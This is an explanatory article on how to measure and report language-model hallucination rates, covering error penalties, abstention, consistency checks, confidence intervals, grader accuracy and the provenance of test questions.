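People don't state a penalty for errors when they talk to chatbots, as open-rubric questions do. Someone who asks when a museum closes does not add that a wrong answer loses three points. Kalai and colleagues concede this, and say that questions without a rubric are closer to real use. They add that scoring such questions according to the stakes of each one could test whether a model recognises how serious an error would be, though assigning those scores is hard. An open-rubric result therefore describes how well a model can adjust its caution on request, while a result without a rubric describes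 its default behaviour. The open-rubric result may be more relevant to a company that builds a product on a model, because the company can write a threshold into the system prompt.

Ordinary wording doesn't always get a model to abstain. In the preprint that preceded the *Nature* article, OpenAI describes asking an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

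### Four models and a consistency check

In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues test whether a score would encourage a developer to adopt a consistency check, a method that reduces hallucination. A model answers the same question twice, independently, and then checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. Such checks are based on the idea that a model's answers tend to stay the same when they come from facts it has learned and to vary when they are made up.

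The researchers ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026, with and without the check. They used the plain questions first, then rubrics for L = 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives the mean score per question for the two lower penalties.

| Model | No rubric, scored at L = 0 | No rubric, scored at L = 1 | Rubric for L = 0 | Rubric for L = 1 |
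|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

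The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers by 3 to 13 points for every model. A developer who looked only at that column would leave the check out. The second column scores the same responses with a penalty of 1, and the check raises every model's score. The penalty alone therefore reverses the developer's incentive, even if the model isn't told about it.

Stating the penalty also changes the model's behaviour. At L = 1, stating it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, without any check. Claude Opus 4.5 moved most in the other direction, with its accuracy rising from 37% to 46% when the rubric included an instruction to guess.

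Kalai and colleagues emphasise that with open rubrics the check helps at every penalty, including zero, but they replaced the check with a different prompt at zero. Abstaining is pointless at L = 0, so that prompt asks the model to choose the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points in the third column come from this second try and don't show whether abstaining helps.

At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models without the check had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on all 4,326 questions. A negative score means that more than a quarter of a model's attempts were wrong at L = 3, and more than a tenth at L = 9, even though every question stated the penalty for an error. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence.

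The researchers used default settings and did not equalise the cost per model, and newer models have since replaced the four they tested, so the table is a poor basis for choosing between them. The comparison within each model is sounder, and it is cheap to repeat because the whole experiment cost $2,779.

### An exchange rate between answers and errors

The score at L = 1 is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the difference between the two columns without a rubric is each model's error rate. GPT-5 scored 0.49 and 0.05, so 44% of its responses were wrong. With the check it scored 0.42 and 0.28, so 14% were wrong. Per hundred questions, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones with the check, which is about 0.23 correct answers lost for each error avoided. That ratio is also the break-even penalty, so GPT-5 scores higher with the check if the penalty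 for an error is more than about 0.23 of the credit for a correct answer.

The next table repeats this calculation for all four models. The results are calculated from rounded scores, and Kalai and colleagues do not report them. The last column shows the ratio if a system withheld answers at random, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of errors, both counted before the check.

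| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct answers lost per error avoided | The same, declining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.53 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.30 | 1.2 |

Rounding matters most for Claude Opus 4.5, because its changes are small. Its true ratio could be from 0.20 to 0.40, while GPT-5's lies between 0.20 and 0.27.

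All four ratios are well below 1, so the check improves the net score and would also improve any score that penalizes wrong answers more heavily. Gemini's ratio is the highest, but Gemini also had the most correct answers to lose. Its ratio and GPT-5's are both about a fifth of what declining at random would give, so their checks were about equally well targeted. Grok 4's check was the least well targeted by this measure.

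The number of correct answers lost per error prevented is the most direct measure of the cost of abstaining, because it lets readers decide how much an error matters. If a tester reports that a check loses one correct answer for every four errors it prevents, a hospital and a trivia app can each judge whether that is acceptable. But the ratio is an average over all the answers the check withheld, and some of them were surely much more likely to be right than others, so it can't show whether a stricter or looser check would have done better.

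### Curves and forced answers

A risk–coverage curve shows how a system's error rate changes with the share of questions it answers. To draw one, a tester needs a confidence score for every answer, and sorts the answers from most to least confident. The tester then calculates the error rate (the risk) for the most confident tenth of the answers, then for the top two tenths, and so on up to full coverage.

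The hypothetical model from the previous section would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. In this example, its confidence scores sort the questions into five groups of 20, in which it gets 19, 16, 12, 8 and 5 right. The last three columns give the total points at three penalties.

| Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Risk | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1 | 5% | 18 | 16 | **10** |
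| 40% | 35 | 5 | 13% | 30 | **20** | −10 |
| 60% | 47 | 13 | 22% | **34** | 8 | −70 |
| 80% | 55 | 25 | 31% | 30 | −20 | −170 |
| 100% | 60 | 40 | 40% | 20 | −60 | −300 |

Each penalty has its own best coverage, shown in bold. The model should answer 60 questions if an error loses 1 point and only 20 if it loses 9. A score at a single penalty rates the system only at the level of caution it happened to use. The curve also shows whether a low score arises because the model's confidence is a poor guide to which answers are correct, or because it answers too many or too few questions for that penalty.

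Researchers often condense the curve into the area under it, which is the average risk across all levels of coverage. Lower is better. Here the average of the five rows is about 22%. If the confidence scores were worthless, the risk would be 40% at every coverage, and so would the average. If they ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the average would be 13%, because the model would still make 40 errors when it answered everything. The area therefore depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its confidence scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. A tester who mainly wants to measure the second should report the gap between the actual area and the best possible one, which is 9 points here.

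The area under the curve also gives levels of coverage that nobody would choose the same weight as any others. Two curves can cross, so the system with the smaller area may be worse at the coverage a buyer needs. The curve is more informative than the area and takes up little more space.

Obtaining the confidence scores is harder. Some tests request them in the prompt. For example, the official prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, requests a confidence score with each answer, and the benchmark's makers compare stated confidence with accuracy to calculate a calibration error. Kalai and colleagues warn against reading this figure as a hallucination measure, since a model that gets everything wrong and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero. On a risk–coverage curve, the same model would show a risk of 100% throughout. The curve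 also doesn't need the stated percentages to be accurate, as long as higher ones go with better answers. If a system gives no usable confidence scores, a tester can run it with open rubrics at several penalties and plot one point for each to show how its behavior changes with the penalty.

Measuring over-abstention requires a second run that forces the model to answer, because neither a penalty nor a curve made only from the answers given can measure it. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes such a procedure. The model may refuse questions in the first pass, but is told to answer all of them in the second. Comparing the two passes gives a Refusal Index, which measures how well the model's refusals match the limits of its knowledge. In the simplest version, each question that the model declined in the first pass and answered correctly in the second counts as over-abstention.

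The two GPT-5-mini runs in Kalai and colleagues come close to such a test. In the ordinary run, the model declined 63.2% of the questions. With a rubric instruction to guess, abstentions fell by 61.7 percentage points, while correct answers rose by 5.8 points and wrong answers by 55.9. So by declining, the model lost about 250 correct answers over the whole suite and avoided about 2,400 errors. It lost 0.10 correct answers per error avoided, compared with 0.28 if it had declined at random. These are net changes between separate runs, and some answers to questions attempted in both probably changed from right to wrong or the reverse, so a proper test would compare the runs question by question.

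Some forced answers will be right by luck, especially if a question has few plausible answers, and a tester who counts these as knowledge will overstate over-abstention. Asking each question several times and counting only those the model consistently gets right would help. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* lists three further limits on the Refusal Index. The model must be able to follow both instructions, the method may not carry over to safety refusals or non-factual tasks, and the weak signal means that the index needs more questions than an accuracy figure does.

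### An index with a moving threshold

Composite rankings can contain an unstated penalty for errors. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations, including AA-Omniscience. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. The hallucination rate here is the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers.

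Let a be a model's accuracy and H its hallucination rate. The two components contribute 10a + 5(1 − H) of a possible 15 points. Suppose the model answers a test of N questions and replaces one abstention with a guess that has probability p of being right.

If the guess is wrong, there is one more error among the N(1 − a) non-correct responses, so H rises by 1 / (N(1 − a)). If the guess is right, accuracy rises by 1 / N. But H rises too, by about H / (N(1 − a)), because the number of errors stays the same while the pool of non-correct responses shrinks by one. Accuracy carries twice the weight of H, so on average the guess pays if

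2p > (pH + 1 − p) / (1 − a).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − a and collecting the terms in p gives

p > 1 / (3 − 2a − H).

Under Chow's rule the threshold depends only on the penalty, but here it depends on the model's accuracy and hallucination rate. A model with no correct answers and no errors should guess whenever it is more than a third likely to be right, and the threshold rises as either rate increases.

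*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the older version of the suite. The article defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, which can't be right, since the two figures would add up to 142%. With these values, the threshold is 1 / (3 − 1.08 − 0.88), or about 96%. The equivalent penalty is about 25 points per error, although this figure is very sensitive to rounding. Under the net score, the same model should guess whenever its confidence is above 50%.

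On the current suite, the index also gives two leading models very different incentives to abstain. On the October 2026 leaderboard described earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 had 68% accuracy, and its net score can't have been above the leader's 54. It must therefore have answered at least 14% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate at least 44% and its threshold at least 83%. Gemini 4 Argon, with a hallucination rate of 4% and accuracy below 50%, had a threshold of at most 51%.

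The formula gives a value above 100% when 2a + H is greater than 2. For example, a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and 21 wrongly, and abstains on 9, would contribute 7.0 + 1.5, or 8.5 points. If it answered one more question correctly instead of abstaining, its accuracy would rise to 71%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 21/30 to 21/29, so the correct answer would slightly lower its contribution, to 8.48. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 2a + H was 1.96, just below the point where this happens.

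A program that declines every question gets the full 5 points for not hallucinating. Gemini 3 Pro Preview would get about 6.0 from the two components together, only slightly more, although Gemini's net score was 13 and the program's would be 0.

The two components have some merit because they separate knowledge from the tendency to guess, and a model can't earn more than a third of the available points by abstaining alone. It is also doubtful that any developer tunes a model to a term worth 5% of one index. But using the overall error rate in the second component would be a small change and would remove the oddities. The contribution would then be 10 points times accuracy minus 5 points times the error rate, and the threshold for answering would be one third for every model. The index also treats abstention inconsistently. Another 10% of it comes from HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question refinement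 of Humanity's Last Exam that gives credit only for correct answers, so the best policy on that test is always to guess.

### Who chooses the penalty?

Someone who can choose L after seeing the results can often choose which models do well. In the results Artificial Analysis (2025) published in November, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Anthropic led the index that subtracts errors because its models had the lowest hallucination rates.

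The figures below show how the same SimpleQA responses, without a rubric and without the check, would have scored under two higher penalties. They are again calculated from the rounded shares in Kalai and colleagues.

| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | −0.13 | −1.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | −0.83 | −3.47 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | −0.92 | −3.74 |
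| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | −0.53 | −2.33 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last at L = 0. As the penalty L rises, it passes Grok 4 at about 0.7 and GPT-5 at about 0.9, and it is second from L = 1 onwards. Gemini 3 Pro is first at every L because it has both the most correct answers and the fewest wrong ones. The choice of L can change which of two systems ranks higher only when one has more correct answers and the other has fewer wrong ones.

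The tester also loses that power by publishing the raw counts. For a fixed set of responses, the score is accuracy minus the penalty L times the overall error rate, so anyone with both rates can calculate it for any L. The penalty at which two systems swap rank is the difference in their correct answers divided by the difference in their wrong answers. Reporting that penalty with a comparison ("Claude Opus 4.5 is ahead of GPT-5 if the penalty for an error is more than 0.9 of the credit for a correct answer") is more useful than declaring a winner.

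A model may behave differently once it knows the penalty, so each open-rubric score needs its own run, and the report should say whether the model saw the rule. The report should count partial answers separately so that readers can decide for themselves whether a half-right answer is an error. It should also give separate counts for the main subject areas in a mixed suite, because a single L won't fit all of them. Artificial Analysis, for example, scores legal work more severely than general knowledge. On Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal drafting tasks, it gives a task no credit if the output contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is.

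The arguments and evidence support reporting a fairly small set of figures: the counts of correct, wrong, partial and declined responses without a rubric; scores at several penalties, such as 0, 1, 3 and 9; and the share of declined questions that the system gets right when a second run forces it to answer. A developer with confidence scores can add the risk–coverage curve. A tester who wants one headline number should use the score at a penalty that suits the intended use, explain the choice, and fix the penalty before running the test.

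## How many questions stand behind the figure, and how uncertain is it?

A system that makes no errors in a test can still have a sizeable error rate. With a true error rate of 5.8%, it would have a 5% chance of answering 50 questions without an error, because 0.942^50 is about 0.05. Zero errors in 50 attempts is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 5.8%. For zero errors in 500 attempts, the limit is 0.6%. For zero errors in n attempts, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

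The true rate is the rate the system would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a suite as a random draw from that supply. Even a very precise SimpleQA rate therefore applies only to questions as hard as SimpleQA's.

The number of attempts matters as well as the size of the suite. If a system declines 90% of a 500-question suite, only 50 attempts remain. If the system makes no errors on those, the tester can put its error rate across all 500 questions below 0.6%, but its error rate on attempted questions only below 5.8%. The tester would need 5,000 questions to get 500 attempts from this system.

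### An interval for a small rate

The standard error measures how much a rate would typically vary from one random set of questions to another. For an observed rate p over n responses, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). If a system gets 20 of 500 attempts wrong, its rate is 4% and its standard error is 0.9 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 2.3% to 5.7%.

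This interval works badly for small rates. With zero errors the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and wrongly implies certainty. With 50 attempts, its lower end is negative whenever the observed rate is below about 7%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates to see how often different intervals contained the truth. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, performed well even on smaller samples. For k errors in n attempts, with z = 1.96, it is

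(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4).

The first term is roughly the error rate after adding two wrong answers and two right ones, which prevents the interval from having zero width. For 20 errors in 500 attempts, it is 21.9 / 503.8, or 4.35%. The second term is 1.75 percentage points, so the interval runs from 2.6% to 6.1%.

| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
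|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong in 500 | 2.3% to 5.7% | 2.6% to 6.1% | 2.5% to 6.1% |
| 2 wrong in 50 | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| 0 wrong in 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |

The upper limit in the last row is 7.1% instead of 5.8% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the earlier limit put the whole 5% at one end. The exact interval comes directly from the binomial distribution. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because the exact one tends to be wider than necessary, but the difference is small in these cases. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates both.

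The first two rows have the same 4% rate, but only the first is much use to a buyer who needs a rate below 10%. The legal research test by Magesh and colleagues had 202 questions, so a hallucination rate of 17% has an interval of about 12% to 23%.

When a hallucination rate is the share of non-correct responses that are wrong, n is the number of non-correct responses. Artificial Analysis lists 3,000 questions for AA-Omniscience v1.1, half as many as in the original suite. Gemini 4 Argon answered fewer than half of them correctly, so its 4% hallucination rate is based on more than 1,500 responses, and its interval is no wider than about 3.1% to 5.1%.

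### Telling 4% from 5%

Comparing two systems takes far more questions than showing that one of them is fairly accurate. Power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. A simplified version of Miller's sample-size formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²,

where d is the difference and V is the variance, per question, of the difference between the systems' results. The 1.96 is for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 is for 80% power. If each system answers its own random sample of questions, V is 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0859. Dividing by 0.01² gives about 6,700 questions per system. For the error rate when answering, these have to be attempts, so two systems that each decline 90% of questions would need about 67,000 questions each.

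Testing both systems on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. That number then depends on how often only one system is wrong. V is the share of questions that only A gets wrong, plus the share that only B gets wrong, minus d². In each row below, A's error rate is 4% and B's is 5%.

| Both wrong | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Questions needed |
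|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 6,700 |
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 3,900 |
| 3% | 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

In the first row the errors overlap only by chance, so the only benefit of using the same questions is that the tester writes one set instead of two. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that V is usually close to the variance of one model's results, p(1 − p). That rule gives about 3,400 questions here. But it comes largely from tests of tasks like coding and maths, and may not hold for rare factual errors.

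A paired comparison needs both systems' results on every question, not just their published percentages. The overall error rate counts every question for both systems, but if they abstain on different questions, their error rates when answering have different denominators. A tester can still compare those rates with a bootstrap, which draws questions at random with replacement, keeps both systems' responses to each one, recalculates the two rates, and repeats the process several thousand times. The spread of the differences between the rates gives the interval. This method is for larger tests, since Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items.

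### Questions from the same document

The calculations so far assume that errors on different questions are independent. If a system misreads one table in an annual report, it may get all ten questions about that table wrong, and those ten errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Miller adjusts for this with a clustered standard error. Each wrong answer scores 1 and any other response scores 0. For every pair of questions from the same document, the tester multiplies the two scores' differences from the average score. The tester then adds up these products, counting each pair in both orders, and divides the sum by the square of the number of questions. Adding the result to the square of the ordinary standard error and taking the square root gives the clustered standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was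 1.34 points, and the ordinary one was 0.44. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the number of independent questions, DROP's 9,622 questions gave roughly the precision of 1,000 independent ones.

When a suite asks several questions about each document, a tester can estimate its effective size in advance by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions per document and r is the correlation between results on the same document. A suite with 500 questions on 50 documents and an r of 0.2 has an effective size of 500 / 2.8, or about 180. The interval for a 4% rate then widens from 2.6–6.1% to about 2–8%.

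Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that errors in a long answer cluster too. If errors in the same answer have a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 claims from a hundred answers of 30 claims each give an estimate about as precise as 770 independent claims would. A rate per claim therefore needs the number of answers beside it. Even the clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few documents or answers. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on it contained the true rate less often than they should when samples were small.

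### What repeated runs add

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers often run a suite several times and average the results. The variance of the averaged rate is

(between-question variance + within-question variance / K) / n,

where K is the number of runs. The first term reflects the fact that some questions are harder than others, and the second reflects the randomness of the model's answers. Extra runs reduce only the second term.

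Repeated runs would add nothing if a model got the same 4% of questions wrong every time, but five runs of 500 questions would be as good as one run of 2,500 if it had a 4% chance of error on every question. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured where real models fall between these extremes, using 16 models, 99 programming problems and five runs under each of two prompts. On average, a model had the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the uncertainty interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

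Hallucination tests are likely to show some of the same stability, though they may not behave in exactly the same way. A model can give a different wrong answer each time, as the chatbot did with Kalai's dissertation, and still get the same grade. Abstentions may be less stable, because a model close to its threshold for answering may answer in one run and decline in the next, which would also change the number of attempts.

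Treating every run as a new set of questions makes a result look more certain than it is. When Zhou and colleagues pooled all five runs this way, the intervals were about half the correct width for predicting performance on new problems. They were also about twice the correct width for these 99 problems alone, because pooling treated differences in difficulty as random noise. The right interval depends on whether the reader cares about the questions in the suite or about others like them, and readers of hallucination rates nearly always care about the others.

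Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, with scores from its own runs. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But if both sides used the same questions and the standard error allows for the choice of questions, as Miller's does, the comparison was too lenient and could have missed modest inflation in the developers' scores.

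Repeated runs are more valuable for comparing two systems. Pairing the systems' answers by question removes much of the variation in difficulty, so randomness in the answers accounts for more of the remaining variation. Wang gives the example of models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. With separate samples and one answer per question, a difference must reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers that threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

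Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience v1.1 once, but it runs most of its suites with fewer than 200 tasks three or five times. One run is enough to calculate an interval for a single rate, because the ordinary standard error already includes variation between questions and between runs. Two or three runs are needed to separate the two. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, is a poor substitute for repeated runs. Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the differences between questions.

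### Correcting for the grader's errors

More questions and more runs won't help if the grader keeps making the same mistakes. Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of sound answers that it passes.

Let θ be the true hallucination rate and p the share of answers the grader flags. Some of these are hallucinated answers that it caught, and the others are sound answers that it flagged by mistake:

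p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ).

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (Se + Sp − 1)θ + (1 − Sp), and so

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

If a grader has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity and flags 4% of answers, the true hallucination rate is 0.02 / 0.88, or about 2.3%. In 1,000 answers, the grader would catch about 20 of the 23 hallucinations and wrongly flag about 20 of the 977 sound answers, so roughly half of its flags would be false. When the true rate is low, even a small error rate on sound answers can make many of the flags false.

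Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models. Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from answers that people have labelled, and Lee and colleagues include this in the interval. In our notation, the variance of the corrected rate is

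[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where people have labelled m₀ sound answers and m₁ hallucinated ones.

Suppose the 4% comes from 1,000 attempts, and the grader wrongly flagged 4 of 200 sound answers and caught 45 of 50 hallucinated ones. If its accuracy were known exactly, the interval around 2.3% would run from 0.9% to 3.7%. Including the uncertainty in its accuracy widens this to between zero and 4.8%. Most of the extra width comes from the specificity estimate, so for a system that rarely hallucinates, the tester should spend most of the labelling budget on sound answers. (Lee and colleagues also make small-sample adjustments, which this example leaves out.)

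The formula gives a negative result here if the observed rate is below 2%, because false flags alone should have produced more than that. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, since the denominator is then close to zero.

Prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo recommends, avoids estimating the two numbers separately. In its simplest form, people label a random sample of the tested answers. The tester subtracts the grader's rate on that sample from the human rate, then adds the result to the grader's rate on the whole test. Arawjo's software gives no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. Lee and colleagues show that the method can be biased if the labelled sample has a different mix of answers from the rest of the test.

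### How far graders disagree

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement on 900 answers. Three small models each answered 300 questions from established datasets, and a human annotator marked each answer as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference or included a false specific claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers. Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

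Seven language models then graded the same answers under two main prompts. The strict prompt required the reference to support everything in the answer, while the factual prompt allowed true additions. The table shows the share of Mistral-7B's 300 answers that each grader flagged, calculated from the published differences. The human annotator flagged 51%.

| Grader | Strict prompt | Factual prompt |
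|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 59% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 54% |
| GPT-5-nano | 69% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 36% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | 13% |

GPT-5.4's rate fell by 40 points when only the grading prompt changed. The references were short, so a correct answer with an extra true detail often failed the strict test. Even with the factual prompt, the graders' rates ranged from 13% to 59%. A grader can also come close to the right overall rate while misjudging individual answers. Claude Opus 4.7's rate of 52% was within two points of the annotator's, but it wrongly flagged 24 answers and missed 20 hallucinations.

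These graders had lower specificity than the 98% in the example above. Among the four commercial models using the factual prompt, GPT-5-mini did best when grading Gemma's answers, wrongly flagging 11 of 186 sound answers and catching 93 of 114 hallucinated ones. With that accuracy, it would report a rate of about 9% for a system whose true rate was 4%. Its bias also depended on which model's answers it graded. With the strict prompt, it overstated Gemma's rate by 19 percentage points and Mistral's by 38. A correction calculated from one model's answers may therefore be wrong for another's.

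A single accuracy score for the grader isn't enough to make the correction. On answers based on supplied documents, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found two graders with almost identical balanced accuracy, about 82.7% (the average of sensitivity and specificity). The grader the paper calls pplx missed 31.5% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2% of sound answers, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. If a system's true hallucination rate were 4%, the measured rate would be about 6% with pplx and about 31% with gpt-6-sol.

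Agreement is much better on some tasks. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports kappas of at least 0.93 between a language-model grader and two people on 400 short answers, which included maths problems with unambiguous solutions. People also disagree with each other when they check an answer against a document. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators reached a kappa of only 0.46, though the researchers had picked answers that were likely to be hallucinated. The human labels used to calculate a sensitivity figure can therefore be doubtful.

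Checking a grader's flags by hand can show that many of them are wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 606 flagged instances in medical answers. Only 284 were true hallucinations, and 235 were the grader's mistakes. Most of the others involved a different source or a different version of the guidelines. An audit of flags can't find the hallucinations that the grader missed, so people also need to label a sample of the answers it passed.

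### What to print beside the rate

A reader needs the number of questions, the number of attempts, the counts of right and wrong answers, an interval, the number of runs and the grader's measured agreement with people. All of this fits in a few lines:

"In one run of 620 questions, the model answered 480 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declined 120. Its error rate when answering was 4.0% of 500 attempts (95% Wilson interval 2.6% to 6.1%, before correction for grader error). On 250 answers labelled by people, the grader flagged 45 of the 50 hallucinated answers and 4 of the 200 sound ones."

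If several questions share a document, the note should also give the number of documents and an interval that allows for clustering. The grader's counts are more useful than a kappa alone because a reader can use them directly in the correction.

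## Which facts about the corpus, the system and the run change the result?

A provenance record is the set of facts, printed with an error rate, that identifies the questions, the documents, the build and the date. Without one, a reader who sees an error rate of 4.0% with an interval of 2.6% to 6.1% can tell how precise the test was, but not whether the questions came from tax law or pop trivia, or whether the model had a search engine.

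Some of these facts barely affect the rate, while others can halve it. On *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. The test has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The system answers each one and then two follow-ups, which another model writes to suit the conversation. Every prompt asks for citations.

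In the first three subjects, a grader built on GPT-5-mini extracts claims from the answers, searches the web and reads the cited sources, including PDFs. It marks a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. In programming, it marks a whole response as hallucinated if the response installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
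|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The averages are a little odd, because they combine three rates per claim with one rate per response.

### The source corpus

Without search, the same Claude model would have a rate of 45% on a suite of only legal questions and 84% on a suite of only research questions. A record therefore needs to list the subjects and the number of questions in each, because a label like "professional knowledge" is too vague.

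Subject may matter less than obscurity, though. Half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, while its legal questions include bar-exam problems, such as whether a witness's testimony is admissible. To separate the two factors, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions in five fields. In art and research, they used the same question templates for little-known works and for works they had invented. The field made no clear difference. Models tended to answer questions about little-known works incorrectly but were more likely to abstain on invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a little-known paper leaves enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess, but too little to make it correct. So the record should include some measure of obscurity, such as a range of citation counts.

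A report should also say how the questions were chosen, and especially whether any were kept because a model had failed them. *HalluWorld* (2026), for example, has a "hard subset" made up of the 12 combinations of level and text format on which at least five models had hallucination rates of 20% or more. Even the best model on this subset, OpenAI's o3, averaged 15.5%, but high rates are to be expected because the subset was chosen for them.

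Choosing questions because a model got them wrong can also distort comparisons. Suppose models A and B each get 20% of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the questions A got wrong, and A repeats its mistakes, A will get every question in the new suite wrong and B will still get 20% wrong. Real models share many errors, so the distortion is smaller in practice, but the record should name the models whose failures were used to choose the questions. For SimpleQA, these were four OpenAI models.

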